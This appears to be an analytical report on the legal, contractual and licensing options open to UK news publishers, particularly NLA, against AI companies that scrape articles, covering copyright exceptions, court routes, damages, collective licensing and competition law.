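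Publishers can also sue over what a chatbot shows people in the UK. In a 2021 case brought by Warner Music, the Court of Appeal held that TuneIn, an American company, had infringed UK copyright by offering UK users links to foreign radio stations. The developer of a chatbot that reproduces articles for British users might be liable on similar grounds, wherever it trained the chatbot. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini. The opinion isn't binding, even in the EU, but a UK court could take account of it.

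For a UK case, a dated AI answer that a tester received in the UK is more useful than additional log entries. The tester should save the answer promptly, because the AI company can block the prompt that produced it, as Stability did.

An English court can sometimes apply another country's copyright law. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), a case about Star Wars helmets, the Supreme Court allowed a claim under American copyright law against a defendant who lived in England. A British AI company that scraped articles onto American servers might face a similar claim, but could then raise American defences, including fair use.

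### Exceptions a scraper might use

The exception for temporary copies, which decided *Meltwater*, covers a copy only if it is transient or incidental and an essential part of a technical process. The copy's only purpose must be to pass material through a network or to allow a lawful use, and it must have no economic value of its own. A collection of articles kept for training would not qualify, because it lasts until somebody decides to delete it.

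Grounding is a closer case because an AI company could argue that its system fetches a page, uses it to answer one question and automatically deletes it. *Infopaq* gives this argument some support. The Danish company scanned newspaper articles, turned the scans into text files and extracted a few words around each search term. The EU court accepted that the exception could cover all those copies if the system deleted them automatically when it no longer needed them, but it didn't cover the final printouts.

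But Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse fetched pages to answer other people. A copy kept for reuse lasts longer than the first answer requires, and arguably has a value of its own because it saves the company from fetching the page again. Publishers could check for such copies by changing an article and seeing whether the chatbot still repeats the old version.

Section 29A of the Act allows people who already have lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. A university could rely on this exception to study how newspapers report crime, but a company training a commercial chatbot could not. The university would infringe copyright if it passed its copies to that company without permission. Website terms can't override the exception, so NLA should check whether a suspicious visitor is a researcher before it sends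 a demand.

The Act also allows "fair dealing" for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and quotation. Meltwater's clients relied on the first two and failed, partly because their use was commercial. The Court of Appeal called the news reporting argument "absurd". The broader quotation exception was added later, in 2014, and might protect a chatbot that quotes a sentence and credits its source. It would be much less likely to protect one that reproduces most of an article.

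In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception that would have let AI companies train on any work whose owner had not opted out, but it has since backed away. According to Pinsent Masons' *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues*, ministers published their reports on AI and copyright in March 2026 but ruled out immediate changes to the law on training. They promised to gather more evidence and keep licensing under review, but gave no timetable. Commercial AI companies therefore still have no training exception in the UK, and publishers have no new right to find out which articles a company used.

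### Charging £500 an article

Some publishers are trying to rely on contracts instead of copyright law. In June 2026, 31 UK websites added "search-only contracts" to their terms, backed by the campaign group Movement for an Open Web. Ponsford (2026) explains in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* that the terms forbid AI companies from copying and reusing articles, and typically charge £500 for each article taken without permission. The publisher questions a chatbot to show that it has used an article, then invoices the chatbot's owner. If the owner doesn't pay, the publisher makes a small claim in the county court.

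A contract claim is attractive because the publisher only has to prove that there was a contract and that it was broken, not that a substantial part of a work was copied or where the copying took place. The plan is weakest on whether a contract existed, because it relies on the view that AI companies "agree to the terms the moment they access our site", as Chris Dicker, whose company owns Trusted Reviews, told PPC Land (2026).

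Under English law, a machine can make a contract for its owner, as car park barriers do every day. But the owner, like any other party, is bound only by terms it had reasonable notice of beforehand. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver was not bound by conditions that his ticket referred to, because the contract was already made when the machine issued it. The association representing Meltwater's clients used this case to argue that people can't accept a website's terms before they open the page. The Court of Appeal left the question open, noting that the answer might differ between publishers.

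A link at the bottom of an article has the same problem as the ticket, since the bot receives it along with the article. A link in robots.txt is better because a bot can read that file before it fetches the article. But this gives the clearest notice to the operators of the best-behaved bots, while the operator of a disguised scraper that never opens the file can more easily argue that it didn't know the terms.

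The publisher could largely remove that excuse by sending the terms to the company. If the company's named bot kept visiting afterwards, the publisher could argue that the company had accepted the terms by its conduct. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), where a motorist who parked beside large, clear signs had agreed to pay £85 for overstaying. If the company wrote back to reject the terms, the court would have to decide whether the bot's later visits still counted as acceptance.

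A court might also refuse to enforce the price. In *ParkingEye* the court upheld the £85 charge, but it would have struck out one that was out of all proportion to the car park's legitimate interest. A harsh term also needs especially clear notice. In a 1988 case, a picture library sent an advertising agency 47 photographs with a delivery note that set a late fee of £5 per picture per day. The agency returned them late and was billed nearly £3,800. The Court of Appeal held that the library hadn't done enough to draw attention to the fee, and let it recover only a reasonable sum.

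An AI company would make the same argument about a charge of £500 an article. According to PPC Land, AI bots scrape Trusted Reviews about 200,000 times a day. If only one visit in a thousand took a new article, the bill would be £100,000 a day. A publisher would have a better chance of defending the charge if it could show that other customers paid a similar price.

Even a valid contract binds only the parties to it. If an AI company bought the article from a third-party scraper, it never visited the site and so never accepted the site's terms. The publisher would therefore need a log entry or a test page, as well as the chatbot's answer, to show that the AI company visited the site itself.

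A small claim is also limited to £10,000, or 20 articles at £500 each. Filing costs about £50 for a claim over one article and several hundred pounds for the full £10,000. The government's Money Claim Online service accepts claims only against defendants with an address in England or Wales, but an American parent company often runs the chatbot. If a publisher sued the parent and won, bailiffs could take only the parent's belongings. At Google's new London headquarters, for example, they would first have to establish which Google company owned an item.

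### Letters before action and orders to name a scraper

Before starting a claim, the publishers should send the company a letter before action. It should explain the legal basis of the claim, summarise the facts, and state what the publishers want and how they calculated any sum of money. Court guidance suggests allowing 14 days for a reply in a simple case and up to three months in a complicated one. A party that ignores the guidance may have to pay extra costs, even if it wins.

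A company that wrongly threatens someone with a patent or trade mark claim can be sued for making the threat, but that rule doesn't apply to copyright, so NLA has some freedom to make mistakes. It should still be careful, since a false accusation could lose it a customer. It should also save its evidence before accusing anyone and avoid revealing how its test pages work, because a scraper that learns how NLA caught it can change its methods.

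A publisher that has only a network address, and no company to write to, can ask the court for a Norwich Pharmacal order. This requires someone who has become involved in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. It is named after a 1973 House of Lords case in which a drug company wanted to know who was importing its patented product. The applicant must have an arguable case and a genuine need for the information, and normally pays the other side's costs of providing it.

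A hosting company would be a natural target, because it knows who rented the server. An internet provider might only be able to name a household. In *Golden Eye v Telefónica* (2012), owners of pornographic films asked for the names of O2 customers behind more than 9,000 network addresses. The High Court judge was concerned that some of the customers had never downloaded the films, so he refused to let the owners demand £700 from each and insisted on supervising the wording of their letters. A judge would have even more reason for care if a scraper had used a household's connection without its knowledge.

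The household could lead a claimant to the proxy service, and the proxy service to its customer, but each step might require another court order, and some of the companies would be abroad. Since 2022, English courts have had clearer powers to let claimants seek such information from foreign companies. An order may still be hard to enforce, however, and the company may have deleted its records by then.

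Publishers that already have a good enough case to sue an AI company can get more evidence from the company itself, because each side in a High Court case has to disclose documents that it knows harm its own case. Invoices from a scraping company would be very useful to a newspaper that had matched a test page but couldn't identify the visitor.

### Bills that would make bots identify themselves

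Damian Hinds's Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill would spare publishers much of this investigative work when dealing with companies that obeyed it. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, explains that a bot would have to give its operator's name, contact details and purpose. The senior executives and editors of eight national newspapers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. It was due for its second reading, the first main debate, on 16 October 2026.

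Supporters argue that publishers can't negotiate with a company they can't identify. They also say the bill would require little of bot operators, some of which already identify themselves. Gill Dennis, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' report, agrees that publishers need this information but doubts that the bill would be easy to enforce, because it could still be difficult to find a bot's real operator and take action in another country. Her colleague Cerys Wyn Davies adds that transparency won't be enough unless copyright law is also made clearer.

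A company willing to disguise its bot as an iPhone user may also ignore a disclosure rule. The rule would be more useful against AI companies with offices and customers in Britain. It might also let publishers complain about a bot's false name without first proving copyright infringement, depending on how Parliament drafted the penalties.

New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which was still awaiting the governor's signature in late June 2026, focuses on harm. According to Tobitt's June report, a crawler would break the law if it damaged or burdened a news site's operation or caused it economic harm. The publisher could ask for an injunction, damages and the subpoena to identify the operator.

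Its sponsors argue that stealth crawlers take readers away and make publishers pay for extra computing power. A slow scraper might use hardly any computing power, so a publisher would have to prove that the scraper caused some other loss, such as cancelled subscriptions. The subpoena would also add less in England than it might seem to, because Norwich Pharmacal orders already do a similar job. A proposed federal "bad bots" law in the US would have the advantage of applying in every state.

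### Combining claims and paying for them

Several publishers can sue together on one claim form if the court can conveniently deal with their claims at the same time. NLA and the six publishers did this in *Meltwater*. If many publishers started separate claims, a judge could make a group litigation order and decide the common questions once. Each publisher would still have to join and prove its own losses.

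In theory, one publisher could represent all the others without naming them, but they must all have the same interest in the claim. In Getty's case against Stability, one claimant wanted to represent about 50,000 photographers and other contributors whose pictures Stability had allegedly used. The judge refused in January 2025, largely because nobody could tell who belonged to the group without first working out whose pictures Stability had used. A claim for "every publisher this company scraped" would run into the same problem. NLA would do better with a dozen named publishers and a list of articles.

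The choice of court affects how much the publishers could win and how much they would risk:

| Route | Most the court can award | What the loser pays towards the winner's costs |
|---|---|---|
| County court small claim, for breach of website terms | £10,000 | Court fees and little else |
| Small claim in the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court | £10,000 | Court fees and little else |
| Full claim in the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court | £500,000 | Usually up to £60,000 for the trial and £30,000 for assessing damages |
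| High Court | No limit | No fixed cap, and often well over half |

The second row undermines one argument for search-only contracts, because a local newspaper can already bring a small copyright claim without risking a huge legal bill. It may still prefer the contract, because £500 an article is probably far more than it would get for copyright infringement.

### What the publishers could recover

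Damages in England are mainly meant to compensate the claimant. When a company has used articles without permission, the court often asks what licence fee the two sides would have agreed before the copying began. If a scraper took 10,000 articles and a licence would have cost £2 per article, the publishers would get £20,000, while search-only contracts would produce a claim for £5m.

The £2 is only an illustration, but the publishers would have to justify whatever figure they used. Existing licences would be the best evidence, so every deal NLA signs could affect what it can later claim in court. The publishers could instead ask for the defendant's profits from the infringement, but it would be hard to work out how much of a chatbot's profit came from the Newark Advertiser's articles.

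A court can award higher damages if the infringement was flagrant or especially profitable. Evidence that the company disguised its bot, changed IP addresses after being blocked or ignored letters would support such an award. The publishers could also ask for an injunction to stop the copying, which may be worth more than the damages if the company needs fresh news every day. They normally have six years to sue, so they should keep the relevant logs for that long once they suspect a particular company.

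American law can produce much larger sums. Without proof of loss, courts there can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic faced possible awards of this kind when it agreed to a $1.5bn settlement with authors in 2025. British publishers can sue in the US, but they generally qualify for these awards only if they registered their works there in time. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the New York Times and a group of regional US papers have accused Brave, a search and browser company, of selling scraped news to AI developers.

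Winning in London would not guarantee payment from a company abroad. Since July 2025 the UK has been part of an international convention that makes many civil judgments enforceable in most EU countries and Ukraine, but the convention excludes intellectual property. Publishers would have to enforce a copyright judgment under the law of the country where the company keeps its money. In the US that usually means asking a state court to recognise the judgment. Publishers might do better to sue in the company's own country from the start, especially if the company stored its copies there.

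### The planned collective case

Brooker reports that Jones expects mostly settlements, with a collective case within 18 months, or by about the end of April 2028. Settlements are likely when NLA has found a company that sells to British customers and would rather pay for a licence than defend its conduct in public. Meltwater took a licence while still arguing that it didn't need one. A scraper with no British business has less reason to reply and is hard to sue.

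Eighteen months is long enough to start a case but probably not to finish one. The High Court decided *Meltwater* in six months because a judge had ordered a fast trial and the facts were largely agreed. The appeals then took until 2014. Getty started its claim in January 2023 and waited almost three years for a judgment, by which time it had dropped most of the case.

NLA's best first opponent would be an AI company with a UK office whose chatbot reproduces long passages of recent articles for British users. The publishers could then sue over the answers and avoid the problem of where the company made its copies. They would do best to choose staff-written articles that nobody had licensed to the company, and to use test pages to show that its own bot had collected them. The company would also know how strong the evidence was, which would give it good reason to settle before trial.

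## Licences for companies identified as scrapers

A scraping company that decides to settle needs a licence that covers how it uses the articles. NLA already licenses some companies that copy news websites automatically, but it designed those licences for media monitoring, years before chatbots could search the web.

### What NLA sells

A media monitoring firm can buy a licence to copy articles into a searchable database and send its clients links with short extracts. NLA also supplies these firms with articles from its own database, partly to reduce "the need for website scraping", according to InPublishing. If the new service identifies an unlicensed monitoring firm, NLA can sell it the licence its competitors already have.

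Like Meltwater, an AI search engine collects each day's articles, but it uses them to write answers for the public. NLA's licence also limited Meltwater to 256 characters per article. NLA's work with text aggregators, which sell access to large collections of articles, may be a better model than the Meltwater licence. NLA manages publishers' agreements with these companies, including the supply of content.

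The 2026 price list has no licence for AI training or grounding. The scheme covers copying "for internal purposes", according to NLA Media Access' *Details of Licensing Scheme*, and a company that wants to pass articles to outsiders has to contact NLA. The licence terms don't mention AI, and customers may do only what the terms list. The standard terms also forbid customers to build a library or archive of articles, and a training dataset is a kind of archive. Customers can pay 10% extra to keep access to articles for up to a year, or 30% extra to keep it indefinitely, but the copying still has to be internal.

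*New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that NLA was still "looking at its own plans for an AI solution" in March 2026. The companies in the pilot that asked for terms therefore wanted either an ordinary licence or, more likely if they were AI companies, something that NLA had to price individually.

### What a licence might cost

NLA's ordinary fees depend mainly on how many staff the customer has and how much they copy. One public-sector customer agreed to pay £13,041.70 before VAT for the year from July 2025, according to Find a Tender (2025). The basic rate for frequent digital copying is 16.6p per copy. A company that emails 25 newspaper articles to ten staff every fortnight makes 6,500 copies a year and pays £1,079 on top of its basic licence.

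At that rate, an AI company's bill would depend on what counted as a copy. Training on a million articles would cost £166,000 if each article counted as one copy. If a chatbot answered ten million questions using one article each time, and NLA charged for every use, the bill would be £1.66m. The company would want to pay once for each article it fetched, while publishers would want to be paid for each answer.

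Charging by staff numbers would work even worse, because a start-up with five employees can run a chatbot for millions of people. NLA's broadest standard licence, called Gold, costs £10,664 a year for an organisation with up to five staff that copies at least 100,000 articles and links. For an organisation with 50,001 to 75,000 staff, the same volume costs £1,354,952, or 127 times as much. That difference makes sense when the staff are the readers.

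NLA would also have to decide how to share the money. Suppose an AI company paid £1m and NLA kept £200,000 for its costs. An even split among 14,000 titles would give each about £57. If NLA instead shared the money in proportion to the pages taken from each title, a newspaper with a tenth of those pages would get £80,000. Pooled traffic data could help NLA work out each title's share, but a publisher that did not use the service would have trouble proving its own.

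### The Copyright Licensing Agency's AI permissions

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) licenses copying from books, journals, magazines and websites. Some magazine publishers use it instead of NLA. Since May 2025, CLA's business licence has let employees put published material into AI prompts. CLA has added the same permission to its licences for law firms, drug companies, hotels and public administration.

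The permission is for office workers. CLA says an employee can use one article or chapter, or up to 5% of a publication if that is more. The employer must use certain paid business versions of AI tools. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025), nobody may train a model on the prompts or outputs, store the outputs in a database or sell them as part of a product, and CLA can audit a customer's compliance twice a year.

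A press officer could therefore ask a chatbot to summarise a magazine article for a meeting, but a monitoring firm couldn't use a chatbot to summarise coverage for a client. The licence wouldn't help an AI company that had copied a whole news site. In July 2026 the publishers' side of CLA was consulting on similar permissions for schools and universities, which would also exclude training, according to ALPSP's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions* (2026).

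CLA's separate licence for AI developers would cover training, fine-tuning and grounding. CLA originally planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025, but in March 2026 Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which represents publishers within CLA, was only starting to ask publishers to opt in. By then, CLA had built an online store from which AI companies would get the text, and had begun early talks with them.

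Tom West, who runs PLS, gave Tobitt three reasons to expect AI companies to buy a licence. Publishers are blocking more bots, which makes good material harder to get. Lawsuits make unlicensed copying riskier, and AI companies need people to keep writing. The first reason only applies if the blocking works. A company that can still get articles through a disguised scraper is not short of material, so NLA's detection work could also help CLA sell its licence.

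PLS has the experience to distribute the money, having returned £48m to publishers in 2024–25, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*. Finding customers may be harder, since collective licensing for AI training was still "rare" in a 2025 EU survey cited in Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*.

### When paying is cheaper than scraping

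A company deciding whether to buy a licence can compare its price with the expected cost of scraping without one. Suppose a licence costs £20,000 and being caught without one costs £60,000 in damages and legal costs. If the company has a one in four chance of being caught, scraping without a licence costs it £15,000 on average, which is less than the licence. The licence becomes cheaper once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three.

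In general, the break-even chance is the price of the licence divided by the cost of being caught:

| Cost of being caught | Paying £20,000 is cheaper if the chance of being caught exceeds |
|---|---|
| £20,000 (only the unpaid fee) | Never |
| £40,000 | 50% |
| £60,000 | 33% |
| £200,000 | 10% |

In the first row, a company certain to be caught would pay £20,000 whether it bought a licence first or waited for the letter. Better detection alone would therefore never make it cheaper to buy a licence first than to wait.

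NLA's ordinary terms are close to those in that row. A customer that has copied articles without a licence can buy an indemnity for its past copying, which NLA calculates from the current price list and limits to six years. The list includes no penalty. A company that should have paid £20,000 a year for ten years would pay £120,000 at today's prices and save £80,000. This is a sensible offer to an office manager who didn't know that emailing cuttings required a licence, because a penalty might discourage people from owning up, but it would be a poor one to make to a company that disguises its bots.

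NLA could charge companies identified as scrapers more than the list price, but they would agree only if being sued would be worse. English courts often base damages on the unpaid licence fee, so the pressure to accept a higher price would have to come mostly from legal bills, higher damages for flagrant copying or an injunction that cut off their supply of news.

The chance of being caught also depends on whether somebody notices the scraping, identifies the company and makes it pay. If the chances of these steps were 80%, 60% and 50%, the overall chance would be 24%, and scraping would still be cheaper than the licence when being caught cost £60,000. Perfect detection would raise the overall chance only to 30%. Raising the chance of identifying the company to 90% would bring it to 36%, enough to make the licence cheaper. NLA might therefore gain more from test pages that connect scraping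 to a particular company than from spotting a few more bots.

For a foreign company with no assets or business in Britain, the chance of making it pay might be 10% instead of 50%, which would bring the overall chance below 5%. Such a company would buy a licence only if it wanted something else from NLA, such as a reliable supply of articles. If that supply saved the company £8,000 a year in proxy fees and engineers' time, the licence would in effect cost £12,000, and the break-even chance would fall from 33% to 20%.

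The company will also consider whether the publishers would sue. Suppose they have a 70% chance of winning £20,000 in damages. Each side spends £25,000 on the case, and the loser pays £15,000 of the winner's costs. If the publishers won, the company would lose £60,000, but they would gain only £10,000. If they lost, they would be £40,000 worse off. Suing would cost them £5,000 on average, so the company might guess that they were bluffing.

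Ten publishers with similar claims could sue together and share the expense. If their damages totalled £200,000 and all legal costs only doubled, they would gain £102,000 on average. NLA might also be willing to lose money on its first case if winning persuaded other scrapers to buy licences.

### Other ways to get paid

Large publishers can negotiate with AI companies themselves. The New York Times lets Amazon train AI on its articles and use extracts in products such as Alexa speakers, and the Associated Press supplies current news for Google's Gemini chatbot, according to Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner's deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250m over five years.

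Most publishers can't get deals like these. A local paper can be scraped as easily as The Times but has far less bargaining power. Serena Dederding of CLA told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant and former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest.

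SPUR, the coalition that five British news organisations founded in February 2026, aims to create shared standards and licensing frameworks, according to The Irish Times' *UK media groups unite to tackle AI ‘scraping’ of journalism* (2026). It doesn't sell licences or set prices, and its members can still make their own deals. A common standard could eventually make it cheaper for small publishers to sell licences to AI companies, but they would still have to find a buyer.

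With pay-per-crawl, a publisher charges a bot for each page it requests. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Cloudflare’s New Economic Model to Address AI Web Scraping* explains that, in Cloudflare's version, a publisher sets one price for its whole site and can let chosen bots in free. Many publishers could use it, because Cloudflare hosts about 20% of the web, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). A site that charged a penny per request would earn £2,000 a day if bots paid for 200,000 requests a day.

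Cloudflare may recognise and block some bots that don't identify themselves, but it can't charge a bot without knowing who runs it. NLA's new service is aimed at these bots, so it complements pay-per-crawl more than it competes with it.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site post its terms in a form that bots can read. Like robots.txt, these terms work best with operators who intend to respect them. Publishers can also join the RSL Collective, which plans to sell AI companies one licence for all its members' content. It had about 1,500 media members when the Reuters Institute wrote about it in 2026, but its licence wasn't yet active.

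ProRata builds its own AI search tool from licensed articles, so publishers can earn money from it without detecting scrapers. The company puts the tool on publishers' websites, shows adverts in it and gives half the revenue to the publishers whose work contributed to each answer. More than 200 content partners have signed up. Smaller publishers can join, but the arrangement can't recover money from companies that scraped articles for other purposes.

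| Route | Who can use it | What it has produced | Must bots identify themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deals | Mainly large publishers | Large payments to a few companies | No, but the AI company has to want a deal |
| SPUR | Its members | Work on shared standards, no licence sales | Depends on the standards |
| Pay-per-crawl | Sites using a service that offers it | Payments from bots that agree to pay, with little public evidence of the total | Yes |
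| RSL Collective | Sites that join | A planned licence, not yet active when the Reuters Institute described it | Yes, for the posted terms to work |
| ProRata | Publishers that sign up | A half share of the revenue from its search tool | No |

### What happened to Meta's terms

Henry Jones compares NLA's work with publishers' joint opposition to Meta, which got a result, but with help from courts and a regulator.

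The journalism site Nieman Lab revealed Meta's new business terms on 15 October 2026. The terms would have let Meta's bots "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" the websites of its business customers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta delays new terms after challenge from Norway media* (2026). Meta said the change was meant to get accurate information about products for sale and was "not about scraping news sites". Publishers had good reason to judge the terms by their wording, which was much broader than that explanation.

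The dispute moved quickly, as Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, recounts:

- On 16 October, Meta removed the word "train" and limited its use of the content to "advertising and business products".
- On 23 October, it postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November.
- On 28 October, it promised to consult publishers and said this might cause a further delay.
- On 5 November, it withdrew the preview of the terms and paused the changes indefinitely.

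Before the first delay, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, wrote to Meta and arranged a meeting for 21 October, according to *UK competition watchdog 'very alive' to risks from sweeping Meta scraping change* (Tobitt, 2026). The CMA (2026) says the delay two days later followed "active engagement" with its officials. On 28 October, a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies, and a Brazilian court also issued an injunction.

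The publishers' unity still mattered. The Norwegian companies went to court together, and the CMA opened its investigation after complaints from groups including the News Media Association. But Meta was unusually exposed to this kind of pressure because it had offices and customers in the countries concerned, and regulators could ask whether it was abusing a dominant position, which a little-known scraping company probably doesn't have.

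The CMA's case is also at an early stage. The CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026) gives a provisional timetable, with evidence gathering until January 2027. The CMA has to establish that Meta is dominant in a UK market, then decide whether the existing or proposed terms abuse that position. It is using the Competition Act because it hasn't given Meta "strategic market status", which would let it use newer powers over large digital companies. The News Media Association wants it to use those powers, but the CMA won't consider its next proposals for giving companies that status until spring 2027.

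Joint negotiation in Denmark is a less encouraging example. Nearly all Danish news publishers, including the public broadcaster, negotiate with technology companies through one organisation, DPCMO. It has interim agreements with several search engines, including Google and Bing, but none with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google, for Gemini, don't dispute training on Danish articles but won't pay for it. DPCMO sued OpenAI in February 2026. NLA's 14,000 titles may likewise not be enough to persuade a large AI company to buy a licence.

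### What competition law allows publishers to do together

The Competition Act 1998 generally prohibits competitors, including news publishers, from agreeing to fix prices or boycott a customer. If the Telegraph, the Guardian and Newsquest privately agreed that none of them would accept less than £1m from a particular AI company, they could break the law even if the company had scraped all three.

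A collective licence also sets one price for competing publishers' work, but it can spare an AI company from negotiating with thousands of rightsholders. The Act can exempt such an agreement if it brings real benefits, gives customers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. NLA would have a stronger case for exemption if publishers could still sell their own licences, because an AI company that disliked NLA's price could then buy directly from the publishers it wanted.

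An agreement among publishers to block a scraper until it accepted NLA's price would be much harder to defend. Publishers with individual AI deals also shouldn't share their prices with one another through NLA.

If NLA holds a dominant position in licensing news, it must not abuse that position, just as Meta must not. An AI company could also take NLA to the Copyright Tribunal, as Meltwater did, so a very high price might lead to a long legal dispute instead of a quick settlement.

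Some countries have made joint bargaining easier. In 2021 Australia's competition regulator allowed a group of local newspapers to negotiate together with Google and Facebook. The UK has no such special exemption for news publishers, so those who want to bargain jointly have to rely on the general rules or ask the government to change them.

### Archives, researchers and small developers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects that publishers' efforts to block AI companies also harm people who copy web pages for good reasons. The Internet Archive, for example, has saved copies of web pages since 1996. Journalists use these copies to check what a politician's website used to say, and courts sometimes accept them as evidence. EFF compares blocking the Archive to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies of the paper.

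In January 2026, Nieman Lab found that 241 news sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of the Archive's bots. USA Today Co. owned 87% of them, so the count reflects far fewer than 241 separate decisions. But the Guardian and the Financial Times have also restricted the Archive. Gaps in its record of major newspapers could be impossible to fill later.

Publishers reply that AI companies can take articles from the Archive instead of from the publishers' own sites. They have some evidence for this. The Washington Post found in 2023 that the Archive was among the 200 largest sources in a well-known collection of AI training text. However, the Guardian had no documented case of an AI company taking its articles this way when it restricted access. It mainly limited bulk access to its articles. Because historians need only one page at a time, while AI developers want millions, this seems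 better than keeping the Archive out altogether.

British newspapers will not disappear entirely from the historical record, because the British Library and five other libraries have a legal right to copy UK websites, including pages behind paywalls. Readers generally have to visit one of the libraries to see the copies, which is much less convenient than using the Internet Archive, especially for someone abroad.

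EFF's objection applies more to blocking than to licensing. NLA could send demands only to commercial companies and leave archives and academic researchers alone. It would need a way to recognise the archives' and researchers' bots, because Jones's test would flag them too. NLA could publish a list of exempt archives and give researchers a simple way to identify themselves before they begin collecting pages.

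EFF also argues that if AI developers must license everything they use, only the largest companies will be able to afford it. Publishers can fairly answer that a start-up pays for its computers and should also pay for the articles it uses. But a £20,000 licence would be trivial for Google and might be a serious expense for a three-person company with a new search tool. NLA could charge small AI developers less by basing the fee on revenue or the number of answers supplied.
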